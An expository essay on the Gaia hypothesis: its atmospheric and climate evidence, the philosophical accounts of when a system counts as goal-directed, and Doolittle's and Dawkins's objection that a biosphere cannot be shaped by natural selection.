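# The Gaia hypothesis and whether ecosystems can be goal-directed wholes

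## What the Gaia hypothesis says and why it was proposed

The Gaia hypothesis is the proposal that life on Earth and its physical surroundings form a single system, and that this system keeps the planet habitable. The British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed it in the early 1970s. They used "biosphere" for all living things on the planet, and "Gaia", after the Greek goddess of the Earth, for the biosphere plus the air, water, soil and rock it interacts with. Earth scientists accepted much of the idea. Evolutionary biologists were far more hostile, because a planet has no offspring and so, on the usual account of evolution, could not have evolved to do anything for its own good.

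### The observations

Oxygen makes up 21 per cent of the Earth's air, and in the 1960s methane made up about 1.5 parts per million. The two gases react with each other, so the mixture is far from chemical equilibrium, the state it would reach if left alone. Something must keep replacing both gases. Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) estimated how fast. They thought methane could hardly take more than a thousand years to be carried up to the stratosphere and oxidized there. There are about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ methane molecules above each square centimetre of ground, so roughly 10⁹ must oxidize every second, each using up at least three oxygen atoms. The only known source of oxygen apart from life, the splitting of water vapour by sunlight, produced about 1.2 × 10⁷ atoms per second over the same area. Some other source had to be at least a hundred times stronger, and photosynthesis was the obvious candidate.

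The neighbouring planets show nothing similar. Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, set the Earth beside Venus and Mars, and beside an imaginary lifeless Earth whose air they interpolated between the two. Their figures, in millibars of pressure, were these:

| Gas | Venus | Mars | Lifeless Earth (estimate) | Actual Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 90,000 | 5 | 300 | 0.3 |
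| Nitrogen | 1,000 | 0.05 | 30 | 780 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 210 |

Later calculations confirmed that the Earth is unusually far from chemical equilibrium, but found that methane contributes little to this. In *On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres*, Krissansen-Totton and colleagues (2015) computed the energy that each atmosphere would release in reaching equilibrium. The Earth's gases alone would release 1.5 joules per mole, which is ordinary for the Solar System. With the ocean included, the figure rose to 2,326 joules per mole, at least ten times that of any other atmosphere they examined. Nearly all of that comes from the coexistence of nitrogen, oxygen and liquid water, and only 1.3 joules per mole from methane and oxygen. Methane in oxygen-rich air is still a strong sign of life because it disappears so quickly that its presence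 points to a large and continuing source, as the same group explained in *Disequilibrium biosignatures over Earth history and implications for detecting exoplanet life* (2018).

The second observation concerns temperature. The Sun brightens as it ages, and the solar energy reaching the Earth has risen by 30 per cent over the planet's history, according to *Atmospheric Evolution* (Goldblatt, 2017). Under the fainter early Sun, an atmosphere like today's would have left the Earth frozen. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that its average temperature would have been between 5 and 16 degrees Celsius below zero, before allowing for the sunlight that ice reflects. The geologist Ringwood had already concluded in 1961 that, other things being equal, the Earth's first billion and a half years should have been an intense ice age, according to *The faint young Sun problem* (Feulner, 2012).

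Geological evidence, however, suggests that the early Earth had liquid water. According to *Archean Methane Cycling and Life's Co-Evolution* (2025), oxygen isotopes in zircon crystals from Jack Hills in Western Australia point to oceans 4.4 to 4.3 billion years ago. Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Habitability of the early Earth*, also cite pillow basalts, rounded lavas that form only when magma pushes into a body of water. Most researchers explain the warmth by a stronger greenhouse effect, with carbon dioxide and methane as likely contributors, though Heller and colleagues also consider tidal heating by a Moon that was then much closer. If the greenhouse explanation is right, researchers must still explain why the greenhouse effect weakened roughly in step with the Sun's brightening.

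The third observation is that organisms intensively reuse scarce elements. Living things need nitrogen, phosphorus, sulphur and various trace elements, which rocks and volcanoes supply slowly. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, describes this reuse with a "cycling ratio", the amount of an element in the biosphere compared with the inflow from outside, and reports that the ratio is far higher than one would expect without life. For example, some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonium, which other organisms can use, and further microbes convert the ammonium back into gas in stages. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* that such loops stop scarce elements from ending up in forms that no organism can use.

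### From Mars to Gaia

Lovelock came to the Gaia hypothesis through work on detecting life on Mars. In the 1960s NASA wanted instruments for this purpose, and most proposals involved searching the soil for microbes like those on Earth. Lovelock, who was working with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, wanted a test that would work whatever Martian life was made of and wherever the probe landed. He recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that he reasoned that organisms must take raw materials from their surroundings and leave their waste there, and that on a planet without oceans they must use the atmosphere for both. A chemical analysis of the air should therefore be enough to detect life.

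By the time Lovelock and Giffin (1969) wrote up the method, infrared astronomy and the Mariner probes suggested that the atmosphere of Mars was close to what lifeless chemistry would produce, so the prospects of finding life there looked poor. Lovelock and Giffin then applied the comparison to the Earth, asking what would happen to its air if life ceased. Nitrogen would slowly oxidize and end up as nitrate, mostly in the sea, and oxygen would fall to a trace. The remaining air would be mainly argon, carbon dioxide and water vapour.

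Lovelock and Giffin then went from detecting life's influence on the air to proposing that life regulates it. The energy needed to ignite organic matter changes by about 70 per cent for each 1 per cent change in oxygen, so a modest rise above 21 per cent would endanger forests. They acknowledged that fires might simply burn off any excess, but thought it more likely that oxygen was actively controlled at a safe maximum. They had little to support the claim of regulation beyond its plausibility.

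Looking back, Lovelock (2003) named two puzzles that led to the hypothesis: what kept such an unstable atmosphere constant, and what kept the climate tolerable as the Sun grew brighter. The novelist William Golding suggested the name Gaia. In *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour also trace the hypothesis to Lovelock's consulting work for research institutes and the chemical industry. Using his own very sensitive detector, he found traces of gases from marine organisms and factories far out over the oceans, and came to think of the air as something that organisms continually make.

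Margulis, who worked on the evolution of cells, joined Lovelock in the early 1970s, and their 1974 paper gave the hypothesis its best-known form. They wrote that either the Earth's chemistry and temperature had stayed within the bounds of life by blind chance for more than three billion years, or life had taken control of them early on and maintained a "homeostasis by and for the biosphere". They described the biosphere as an "active adaptive control system", so they thought it reasonable to ask what each gas in the air was for. Methane production takes up to 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures, which seemed to them too much for methane to be merely a waste product. They suggested that it carries hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen can escape to space and leave oxygen behind. They also suggested that ammonia neutralizes acids and keeps rain near a pH of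 8. They wrote that they were introducing the hypothesis "at least for entertainment" and to provoke new questions.

### Feedback, steady state and homeostasis

The argument depends on three ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is feedback, which occurs when a change in some quantity has effects that alter the same quantity again. When a room cools, for example, a thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room. This is negative feedback, because it opposes the original change. Positive feedback adds to the original change, as when a microphone stands too close to its own loudspeaker and a howl builds up.

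In a steady state, inflows and outflows balance, so a quantity stops changing. A bath with the tap running and the plug out will settle at some level. Opening the tap further makes the water rise until its greater depth drives it out as fast as it comes in, and it settles at a higher level. This slight negative feedback stops the rise but does not return the water to its old level.

Homeostasis is a stronger notion, which means keeping a quantity within a range by responses that oppose disturbances. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word to describe this process in bodies. Lovelock and Margulis used the standard example of a person whose core temperature stays the same while the surrounding air ranges from 0 to 45 degrees Celsius, because the person sweats or shivers.

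Given these distinctions, part of the 1974 argument looks weak. Lovelock and Margulis asked how a system in which life actively cycles the gases could be stable in the long run without homeostasis. As the bath example shows, flows can balance without a regulator. The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell has raised a similar objection to the atmospheric evidence. In Boyle's summary, chemical disequilibrium requires only that life affects its environment. To show homeostasis, one has to disturb the system and observe its response.

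Lovelock and Margulis noted that nobody can experiment on a whole planet at will, but that the brightening of the Sun was something like such an experiment, and Earth's temperature had apparently stayed steady through it. If it did stay steady, which geologists dispute, the climate record is much better evidence for regulation than the composition of the air.

### Four claims under one name

Since 1974, "Gaia" has stood for several claims of very different strength. The weakest is that life affects its environment, which almost nobody now denies. In a 2014 review of Tyrrell's book *On Gaia*, Wilkinson repeats Tyrrell's observation that many scientists would have defended a purely non-biological account of the Earth's surface when Lovelock began, but hardly any would today.

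A second claim, known as coevolution, is that life and the environment change together, each altering the conditions for the other. For example, photosynthetic microbes added oxygen to the air, which poisoned many older forms of life and drove others into airless mud. This claim is also widely accepted. The remaining dispute is mostly about the label, since Tyrrell treats coevolution as a rival to Gaia and Wilkinson treats it as part of Gaia.

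Supporters and critics of the Gaia hypothesis can agree that some biological feedbacks stabilize conditions on Earth. The open question is whether these outweigh the feedbacks that destabilize them. RealClimate (2006), a climate science website, described a weak version of the hypothesis as no longer controversial. In this version, negative feedbacks regulate the chemistry of the planet's surface, and many of them involve life. Kirchner (2003), one of the hypothesis's most persistent critics, accepted in *The Gaia Hypothesis* that such feedbacks exist but rejected the generalization that life's effects are stabilizing on the whole. His example was carbon dioxide. Its concentration had risen by about 35 per cent since pre-industrial times, while the rates at which the land and the ocean take up carbon had each risen by only about 2 per cent. An adjustment of 3 to 4 per cent in the natural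 flows would have prevented the rise. In many cases, he thought, the climate may have stayed fairly stable in spite of living things.

The boldest claim is that life stabilizes conditions for its own benefit. This could mean that the stable conditions happen to suit organisms or, more strongly, that conditions are stable because they suit organisms. Lovelock later denied that he and Margulis had ever proposed a purpose, but in their 1974 paper they called the atmosphere a contrivance "for a set of purposes" and asked what methane is for, a question that makes sense only on the stronger reading. Lenton and colleagues report that this apparent appeal to a goal, without an engineer or designer, immediately repelled many scientists.

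The proponents later retreated from it. Lovelock (1989) conceded that the early wording was "sometimes poetic", and restated Gaia as the tightly coupled evolution of life and its material environment, which results in self-regulation. By 1995 he was calling the original statement wrong, in a passage that Kirchner quotes. In the later view, the whole coupled system regulates itself, and the biosphere is one part of that system.

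Boyle argues, however, that without the claim that the system promotes habitability, the Gaia hypothesis is hard to tell apart from plain coevolution. He wants to keep the stronger claim and find a mechanism for it. Donoghue and colleagues likewise treat it as an open and testable possibility that natural selection favours stable cycles of elements as well as the organisms that drive them.

### Lewontin's recipe

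Lovelock and Margulis asked what methane is for, and compared the question with asking what fibrinogen, a clotting protein, is for in blood. Biologists can answer the question about fibrinogen. The protein is there because it helps blood clot, and animals whose blood clotted well survived wounds and left descendants with the same kind of blood. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the general conditions for this sort of explanation, which biologists often call a recipe. Members of a population must vary, the variation must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must inherit it.

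Beak size shows how natural selection works. Suppose the birds on an island have beaks that vary in depth and average 10 millimetres. A drought leaves mostly large, hard seeds, which only the deeper beaks can crack, and the survivors' beaks average 11 millimetres. If their chicks inherit half of this advantage, the next generation averages 10.5 millimetres, and repeated droughts will raise the average further. The process stops if any of three conditions is missing. If all the beaks are identical, none gives its owner an advantage. If beak depth makes no difference to survival or breeding, the average can only change by chance. If chicks do not resemble their parents, each generation starts again at 10 millimetres.

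Natural selection explains sweating and shivering, and so the bodily homeostasis on which the idea of Gaia is modelled. It is hard to apply to a planet, because the Earth has only one biosphere, which has had no parents, competitors or offspring. The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins made this objection in the early 1980s. Lovelock replied with Daisyworld, a model planet on which the growth of two kinds of daisy steadies the temperature, even though the planet has not been selected for doing so.

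This raises two separate questions. The first is how regulation on this scale could arise if the explanation for regulation in organisms does not apply. The second is whether such regulation, if it did arise, would make the whole system goal-directed in the way that a body holding its temperature is, and a bath whose water settles at a steady level is not.

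## What makes a system goal-directed

Philosophers and biologists disagree about why a body that keeps its temperature steady is goal-directed and a bath whose water settles at a level is not. Some look only at how a system responds to disturbance. Others ask where the behaviour came from, whether it keeps the system in existence, or what guides it from outside. A more recent group holds that cells, bodies and collectives are goal-directed to different degrees.

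Four examples show the differences. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after someone nudges it up the side. A thermostat keeps a room warm. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random direction. Its runs last longer when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food. A polluted lake clears in the years after sewage stops flowing into it.

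The lake can clear in two ways. If the river flowing through it carries away half the pollutant each year, the concentration falls from 100 units to 50, then 25, then 12.5, whether or not anything lives there. Organisms may also help clear the water. Water plants take up nutrients that would otherwise feed algae, and the clearer water lets more light reach the plants.

### Recovery and plasticity

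In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that goal-directed behaviour, in animals and machines alike, is "purpose controlled by feed-back" (quoted in *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996). A homing torpedo, for example, steers by the sound of its target. When the ship moves, the angle of the sound changes and the rudder turns. The thermostat and the bacterium fit this description well, but some human goals do not. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts the philosopher Israel Scheffler's point that people can search for the Holy Grail, which does not exist and so cannot send them signals.

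Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel concentrated on two signs of goal-directed behaviour. One is "persistence", their term for a system's return to its course after a disturbance. The other is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from many different starting points. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates both with the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. The level returns to about 90 per cent from above or below (plasticity) and after each new disturbance (persistence).

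### The marble problem

A marble in a bowl shows both signs of goal-directedness, since it returns to the bottom after a push and gets there from any point on the side. A pendulum also shows both, as does a lake that a river flushes clean. Nagel admitted that if all such systems counted, the term "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be useless.

Bedau rejects the view that a system has a goal when people care where it ends up. Bedau argues that undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring where a marble stops does not give the marble a goal.

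Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble fails this test because gravity and its position on the slope fix the force that pushes it back. The heated room passes because the laws of physics allow the heater to be on in a hot room or off in a cold one, and only the thermostat's wiring links the heater to the temperature.

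Bedau considered six readings of this requirement and rejected them all. If the system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes its length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring those forces to be coordinated wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes most real goal-directed systems, since their responses match their disturbances. Requiring a complicated causal chain also fails, because Bedau could imagine a pendulum that has one without being goal-directed, its length depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

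The remaining reading, which Nagel adopted in reply to a critic, makes an exception for the link that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. Once someone disconnects it from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau answered that the marble passes this version too, because smashing the bowl also destroys the balance between the disturbing and restoring forces.

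The two cases differ somewhat, however. An engine still runs without its governor, and a heater still heats with its thermostat disconnected. Smashing the bowl, by contrast, removes the restoring push itself. So Nagel's requirement does identify something real, a response that can be disconnected from the quantity it corrects. Whether every such response has a goal is less clear. A pendulum with a sensor and a motor that returned it to rest would meet this requirement, but many people would hesitate to say it had a goal.

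### Goals that are good for something

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's movement benefits no one. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, or a person used them to check whether a surface was stable, the marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system, even though the marble would roll exactly as before. Similarly, a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

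On this view, a beneficiary must have interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it. Bedau's account therefore needs a theory of which things have interests, but he did not supply one. He also conceded that bringing in value might mean giving up a purely descriptive account of goals.

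Clear water is good for many of the lake's inhabitants, but it does not follow that it is good for the lake, which is why the missing theory matters. Gaia raises the same difficulty. Bedau's marble benefits an animal that contains it or a person who uses it, whereas organisms live inside Gaia and mostly do not knowingly use it for anything.

### Where the behaviour came from

Another way to exclude the marble is to ask why the behaviour occurs. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. On the same account, behaviour has a goal if it occurs because behaviour of that kind tends to bring the goal about.

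*E. coli* swims as it does because ancestors that swam this way found more food and left more descendants. The thermostat switches the heating on because an engineer chose a device that keeps rooms warm. The marble rolls because of gravity and the shape of the bowl, not because rolling tends to bring it to the bottom. The lake's plants take up nutrients because this helped their ancestors to grow. This also clears the water, but that effect is a by-product, meaning it does not explain why the trait evolved or lasted. The philosopher Harley Cahen used this point to argue that ecosystems have no goals of their own.

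*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) compares Nagel's view with a related one held by the biologist Ernst Mayr. For Mayr, a goal-directed process follows an evolved programme, typically a genetic one, that encodes the process's endpoint. The programme exists before the process begins, so the future does not have to cause anything in the present. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a programme but does not seem to have a goal.

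Even where selection has shaped a behaviour, the behaviour's goal may differ from the benefit that explains why it was selected. Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the light level around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In either case, the plankton follow the light because it normally goes with something else they need.

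An origin-based account handles the marble well and explains how goal-directed behaviour can go wrong, as when a bacterium swims towards a harmful chemical that resembles food. Its drawback is that it makes present behaviour irrelevant. A bacterium that formed by chance, identical to an ordinary one atom for atom, would climb the gradient just as well but would have no goal on this account. Likewise, Gaia could regulate the climate perfectly and still have no goal if nothing like selection had produced the regulation.

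### Wholes that maintain themselves

Organizational accounts define a system's goal by what the system is doing now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a part has a function on this view if it helps maintain the organization of the whole, which in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body supplies the heart with oxygen. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to behaviour. They base the standards for its success and failure on self-maintenance rather than evolutionary history.

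The bacterium qualifies because the food it finds lets it rebuild the parts that find food. A warm room does nothing to repair the thermostat, so the thermostat does not qualify. The lake is harder to classify. If its plants keep the water clear and clear water keeps the plants alive, the two maintain each other, at least in part. If mutual maintenance of this kind is enough, an ecosystem or even a planet could have a goal without any history of selection.

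García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that conditions of this kind are too easy to meet. In autocatalysis, a chemical reaction produces a substance that speeds up the same reaction. This process can satisfy the defining conditions of autopoiesis, the best-known theory of self-producing systems, without having any goal. The loop between water plants and clear water may be the same kind of process.

Self-maintenance can still help to tell wholes from parts. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment in which one moves an entity to a random place within its normal environment and asks whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. A bacterium would, as would a honeybee colony, which beekeepers move routinely, but a heart would not unless a surgeon reconnected it. They conclude that the heart is only part of something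 that could have a goal. We can learn little about the biosphere from this test, because there is no larger living environment within which to move it.

### Guidance from outside

Field theory, which the biologist Daniel McShea developed with several colleagues, places the source of direction outside the thing that has the goal. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) uses "field" for any larger physical structure that surrounds an entity and steers it back when it strays. Sea turtles follow the Earth's magnetic field to the beach where they hatched. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that hid the sky. An animal's brain and muscles make such responses possible, but on this theory the guidance comes only from the field.

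For the bacterium, the field is the food gradient. In the heated room, the temperature moves towards a goal, and the heating system directs it. Babcock and McShea also count the sloping bank of a lake as a field, because it directs rain into the water. They accept the marble as goal-directed too, but only minimally, because it is so simple. They consider this broad notion acceptable because philosophers of science freely use the concept of a mechanism, which is no less broad.

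García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory attributes goals to too many physical processes. He separates "terminal" processes, which follow the general tendency of entropy to increase, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. The marble comes to rest as friction turns its motion into heat, so its behaviour is terminal. A bacterium's behaviour is targeted because it uses energy from food to keep itself from decaying. Living things also generate some of their own guidance, which is hard to explain with an account based on external direction.

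This distinction improves on field theory's treatment of the marble, but it does not settle whether Gaia is goal-directed. We would expect a targeted system to have a chemical disequilibrium like the Earth's but, as Tyrrell objected, the disequilibrium does not show regulation. Field theory also fits Gaia awkwardly because, if direction always comes from a larger structure, the planet looks more like a field that directs the organisms within it than like something with its own goal.

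### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Once the marble counts as slightly goal-directed, it makes sense to ask how much more goal-directed a bacterium is. Lee and McShea devised separate measures for recovery and plasticity. Their measure of recovery is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. If 52 out of 100 moves are towards the goal, and chance alone would give 50, then P is 0.04. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

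Their measure of plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the extra distance the system travels for each additional unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. If starting 10 units further away adds 10 units to the journey, S and Q are both 1. If it adds 20 units, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied these measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a chemical attractant concentrated at one end. Recovery was only about 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another closer to the source, though these figures include only bacteria that reached the line. In a second experiment, a person used one finger to find a heat source hidden beneath a metal plate, repeating the task 40 times. Recovery ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 over short and moderate distances, while plasticity was only 0.18.

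The human thus scored higher on recovery and lower on plasticity. Lee and McShea warn against reading this as a comparison of the two species, because the tasks were so different. They think the results suggest that goal-directedness varies continuously and has at least two partly independent components. They do not claim that a high score proves that a system has a goal. It could not, because a marble in a bowl of thick syrup would creep straight to the bottom and score 1 on both measures, well above the bacterium.

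The biologist Michael Levin applies the idea of degrees to levels of organization, and describes cells, tissues and whole organisms as agents with goals of their own. *The scaling of goals via homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, 2022) reports a simulation of the evolution of cells that each kept their metabolism near a set level. The simulated tissues came to solve a larger problem, arranging their cells in the right pattern along the axis of a body. They also recovered from disturbances and stayed stable for long periods, although the simulation had not selected directly for either ability. Selection still shaped the tissues in other ways, so the result is evidence that recovery can be a by-product of selection, not that it can arise without selection.

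Watson (2023) suggests a test for whether a goal belongs to a whole system or only to its parts. The whole must be able to undergo a short-term loss for a long-term gain, and this ability must come from how experience has changed the relationships among its parts. A marble in a shallow dent fails the test because it cannot climb over the rim to reach a deeper hollow. A lake would pass only if earlier episodes of pollution had changed how its species interact in a way that helped it get through a temporary decline to a better state.

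DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject much of this approach. Organisms reliably die, and gravity keeps most of them near the ground, but nobody regards these outcomes as their goals. The same behaviour is also compatible with many goals, and DiFrisco and Gawne see no way to choose among them without reference to natural selection. They also doubt that it helps to attribute a small amount of agency to simple organisms. The wingless ancestors of birds did not fly to a lesser degree, and saying that they did would not explain how flight evolved. They argue that, except in animals with complex minds, goal-directedness is adaptation, which biologists can explain by natural selection and feedback. They conclude that biological agency is a concept without a research programme.

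In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose a broad target, but he agrees that anyone who thinks selection cannot explain agency needs strong evidence. The argument continued in July 2026, when DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is life just different*, 2026) that agency is a psychological concept.

The criticism is strongest against the claim that agency explains what mechanisms and selection cannot, and weaker against the experimental work. In simulations by Pio-Lopez and colleagues, tissues sometimes remodelled themselves suddenly, long after they had settled down. The researchers then observed something very similar in regenerating flatworms, as the simulation had predicted. However, the simulation consisted of feedback loops and selection, so DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the result without accepting that tissues are agents.

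### A perturbation test

The accounts give these verdicts on the four cases:

| Account | Marble | Thermostat | Bacterium | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and plasticity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with Nagel's independent variables | No | Yes | Yes | Only if organisms' responses help to clear it |
| Benefit | No, unless something uses it | Yes, together with its users | Yes | Depends on whether a lake has interests |
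| Origin | No | Yes, through its designer | Yes | No |
| Organizational | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if plants and clear water maintain each other |
| Field theory | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes, to some degree |
| Agency of the whole (Watson) | No | No | Unclear | Only if past experience has reorganized it |

Much of the disagreement concerns which systems deserve the word "goal". Researchers can find out how a system responds to disturbance without settling that first, by going through the following steps:

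1. **State the goal in advance.** Name the quantity, the range in which it should stay and the boundary of the system. Otherwise any outcome, including death, can pass for a goal.
2. **Disturb the quantity.** Push it in both directions and by different amounts, and see whether it returns. The marble passes this step, which shows only recovery and plasticity.
3. **Disable the response.** Disconnect whatever seems to bring the quantity back, leave everything else in place, and repeat the disturbance. If recovery becomes slower or fails, the response was regulating the quantity.
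4. **Separate the goal from its usual companions.** Artificial lights allow an experimenter to vary light without varying oxygen, and so to find out which of them the plankton follow.
5. **Ask why the response exists.** It may be there because of past selection or design, it may help to maintain the system that produces it, or it may be a by-product of something else.

The third step applies the reasoning behind R in Lee and McShea's formula, which subtracts the movement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a lake loses 80 per cent of its pollutant in three years with its plants, and 50 per cent without them. The river and other physical processes account for 50 percentage points of the recovery, and the plants for the other 30. If the lake would lose the pollutant equally fast without its plants, they contribute nothing to its recovery, even if they look healthy.

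A system that passes the first four steps regulates something, as a thermostat does. The origin-based and organizational accounts differ over which facts from the fifth step matter. A response satisfies the origin-based account if selection produced it, and the organizational account if it helps sustain the system it belongs to, even if it began by accident. Bedau would also ask whether the response benefits anything with interests of its own.

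The most useful step in distinguishing regulation from mere settling is to repeat a disturbance, such as the Sun's brightening, with the organisms' responses switched off. This is also the hardest step to carry out on a planet, because researchers can do it only in a model.

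## The objection that a biosphere cannot be selected

Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, and Richard Dawkins, the author of *The Selfish Gene*, raised their objection in response to Lovelock's first book on the subject, *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth* (1979).

Doolittle later recalled finding the book charming about life on Earth but deeply wrong about evolution. The New York Review of Books turned down his review. Margulis helped him publish it in CoEvolution Quarterly (1981), even though it attacked her own hypothesis. It appeared as "Is Nature Really Motherly?", followed by replies from Lovelock and Margulis. Clarke and Dutreuil (2022), in *1981*, count it among the first specialized critiques of Gaia in print.

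### What Doolittle and Dawkins argued

Doolittle began by comparing Gaia to a beehive. Natural selection has shaped the behaviour of individual bees so that together they hold the hive at a steady temperature, though no bee intends it. If Gaia works in the same way, selection must also have shaped the organisms that produce and consume carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and methane. Organisms that help to maintain Gaia must then have "a greater probability of leaving offspring than those which do not", as Doolittle wrote in a passage that Boyle quotes.

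Selection can plausibly favour bee colonies whose workers cool the hive, because a colony that overheats its young will found fewer new colonies than its neighbours. Doolittle saw no similar reason for selection to favour a microbe whose waste gas happens to improve the climate. According to Boyle, Lovelock replied by appealing to emergent phenomena in the climate, and Margulis by pointing to neglected sources of variation in evolution. Neither explained why the helpful organisms would leave more descendants.

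In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins objected to the idea that plants make oxygen because it benefits life as a whole. He argued that bodies have good homeostasis because individuals with better homeostasis passed on more genes. For planets to have acquired it in the same way, there would have to have been "a set of rival Gaias", most of them now dead because their regulation had failed. The successful planets would also have had to seed new planets with copies of their life. Meynell and Lopez reproduce much of this discussion in *Gaia*.

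Dawkins thought that planetary homeostasis would have to develop the way complicated organs do, through selection among copies that accumulate improvements. In a universe full of dead planets, the bad regulators would already have been filtered out, but filtering alone can only pick the best of what chance has supplied. Suppose good regulation takes five separate improvements, and a planet has a one in ten chance of getting each. Only one planet in 100,000 will have all five. If planets with one improvement could fill the universe with copies of themselves, the next improvement would need to turn up in only one of those many copies, and so on up to the fifth.

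Dawkins also considered that Lovelock might reply that ordinary selection among organisms on a single planet had produced its self-regulation. He doubted that anyone could build a working model of this, because it would face the difficulties of group selection, the idea that traits evolve because they help a group rather than the individuals that have them.

### The premises

The main argument has four premises:

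1. The Gaia hypothesis credits the biosphere with traits that exist because they benefit the whole.
2. Only selection at the level of the whole produces such traits.
3. Selection needs a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits.
4. There is one biosphere, and it has no offspring.

It follows that the biosphere has no traits of the kind the hypothesis attributes to it, but not that the climate is unregulated. Doolittle explains in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019) that the traditional critics thought global homeostasis was possible, but only as a lucky by-product of what organisms do for other reasons.

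Premise 1 is a fair reading of the 1974 paper, though not of Lovelock's later statements. Premise 2 goes back to a 1966 book by the evolutionary biologist George Williams. *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle 2025) states it as what Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson called Williams's Principle, "that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level". A heart serves the whole body because selection acted on whole bodies, and those with poor hearts left fewer descendants. A designer can also give a thing parts that serve the whole, as with the thermostat, so the principle doesn't hold for designed things, but nobody in this debate thinks that anyone designed the biosphere.

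Premise 3 is Lewontin's recipe. Doolittle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote in 2012 that units of selection "must have the *capacity to reproduce*".

As for premise 4, life on Earth forms a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade cannot have offspring, because anything descended from it is part of it. Doolittle repeats a quip attributed to the biologist Michael Ghiselin: "Species speciate but genera don't generate."

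Doolittle thinks the objection also applies to most ecosystems, even though the Earth has many of them, because they have what Godfrey-Smith calls too many parents. A newly dug pond may get its algae from one lake, its snails from another on a duck, and its bacteria from the surrounding soil, so there is no particular reason for it to resemble any one older pond. Sober once suggested that this is only an extreme version of having two parents, with a community of *n* members descending from up to *n* earlier communities. Doolittle answers that a child takes all its genes from two individuals and so resembles them more than it resembles strangers. In a community, the mixing that takes many generations in a sexual population can happen in a single step. A community that passed on its members together would be a better candidate for selection.

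### The argument from cheats

The separate argument from cheats concerns competition within the biosphere. Some organisms might improve the environment that all organisms share, but in a way that reduces their own reproduction. Organisms that benefited without contributing would then leave more descendants. Biologists call these non-contributors cheats, without implying any intention.

Suppose the algae in an ocean spend energy making a gas that keeps the planet cool. One cell in a million has a mutation that stops it making the gas, and the energy it saves lets it leave 2 per cent more descendants in each generation. The ratio of mutants to producers then grows by a factor of 1.02 per generation, so the mutants become as numerous as the producers after about 700 generations (1.02⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 1,000,000). That takes less than two years if the algae divide once a day. By then the planet has hardly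 begun to warm, and when it does, the warming will harm mutants and producers alike.

Doolittle argued in 1981 that selection against "irresponsible" behaviour might not take effect for thousands or millions of years, and that by then the irresponsible mutants would have replaced all the others. Dawkins made the same argument about ecosystems in general, and criticised nature documentaries that portray every dung beetle as working for the good of all.

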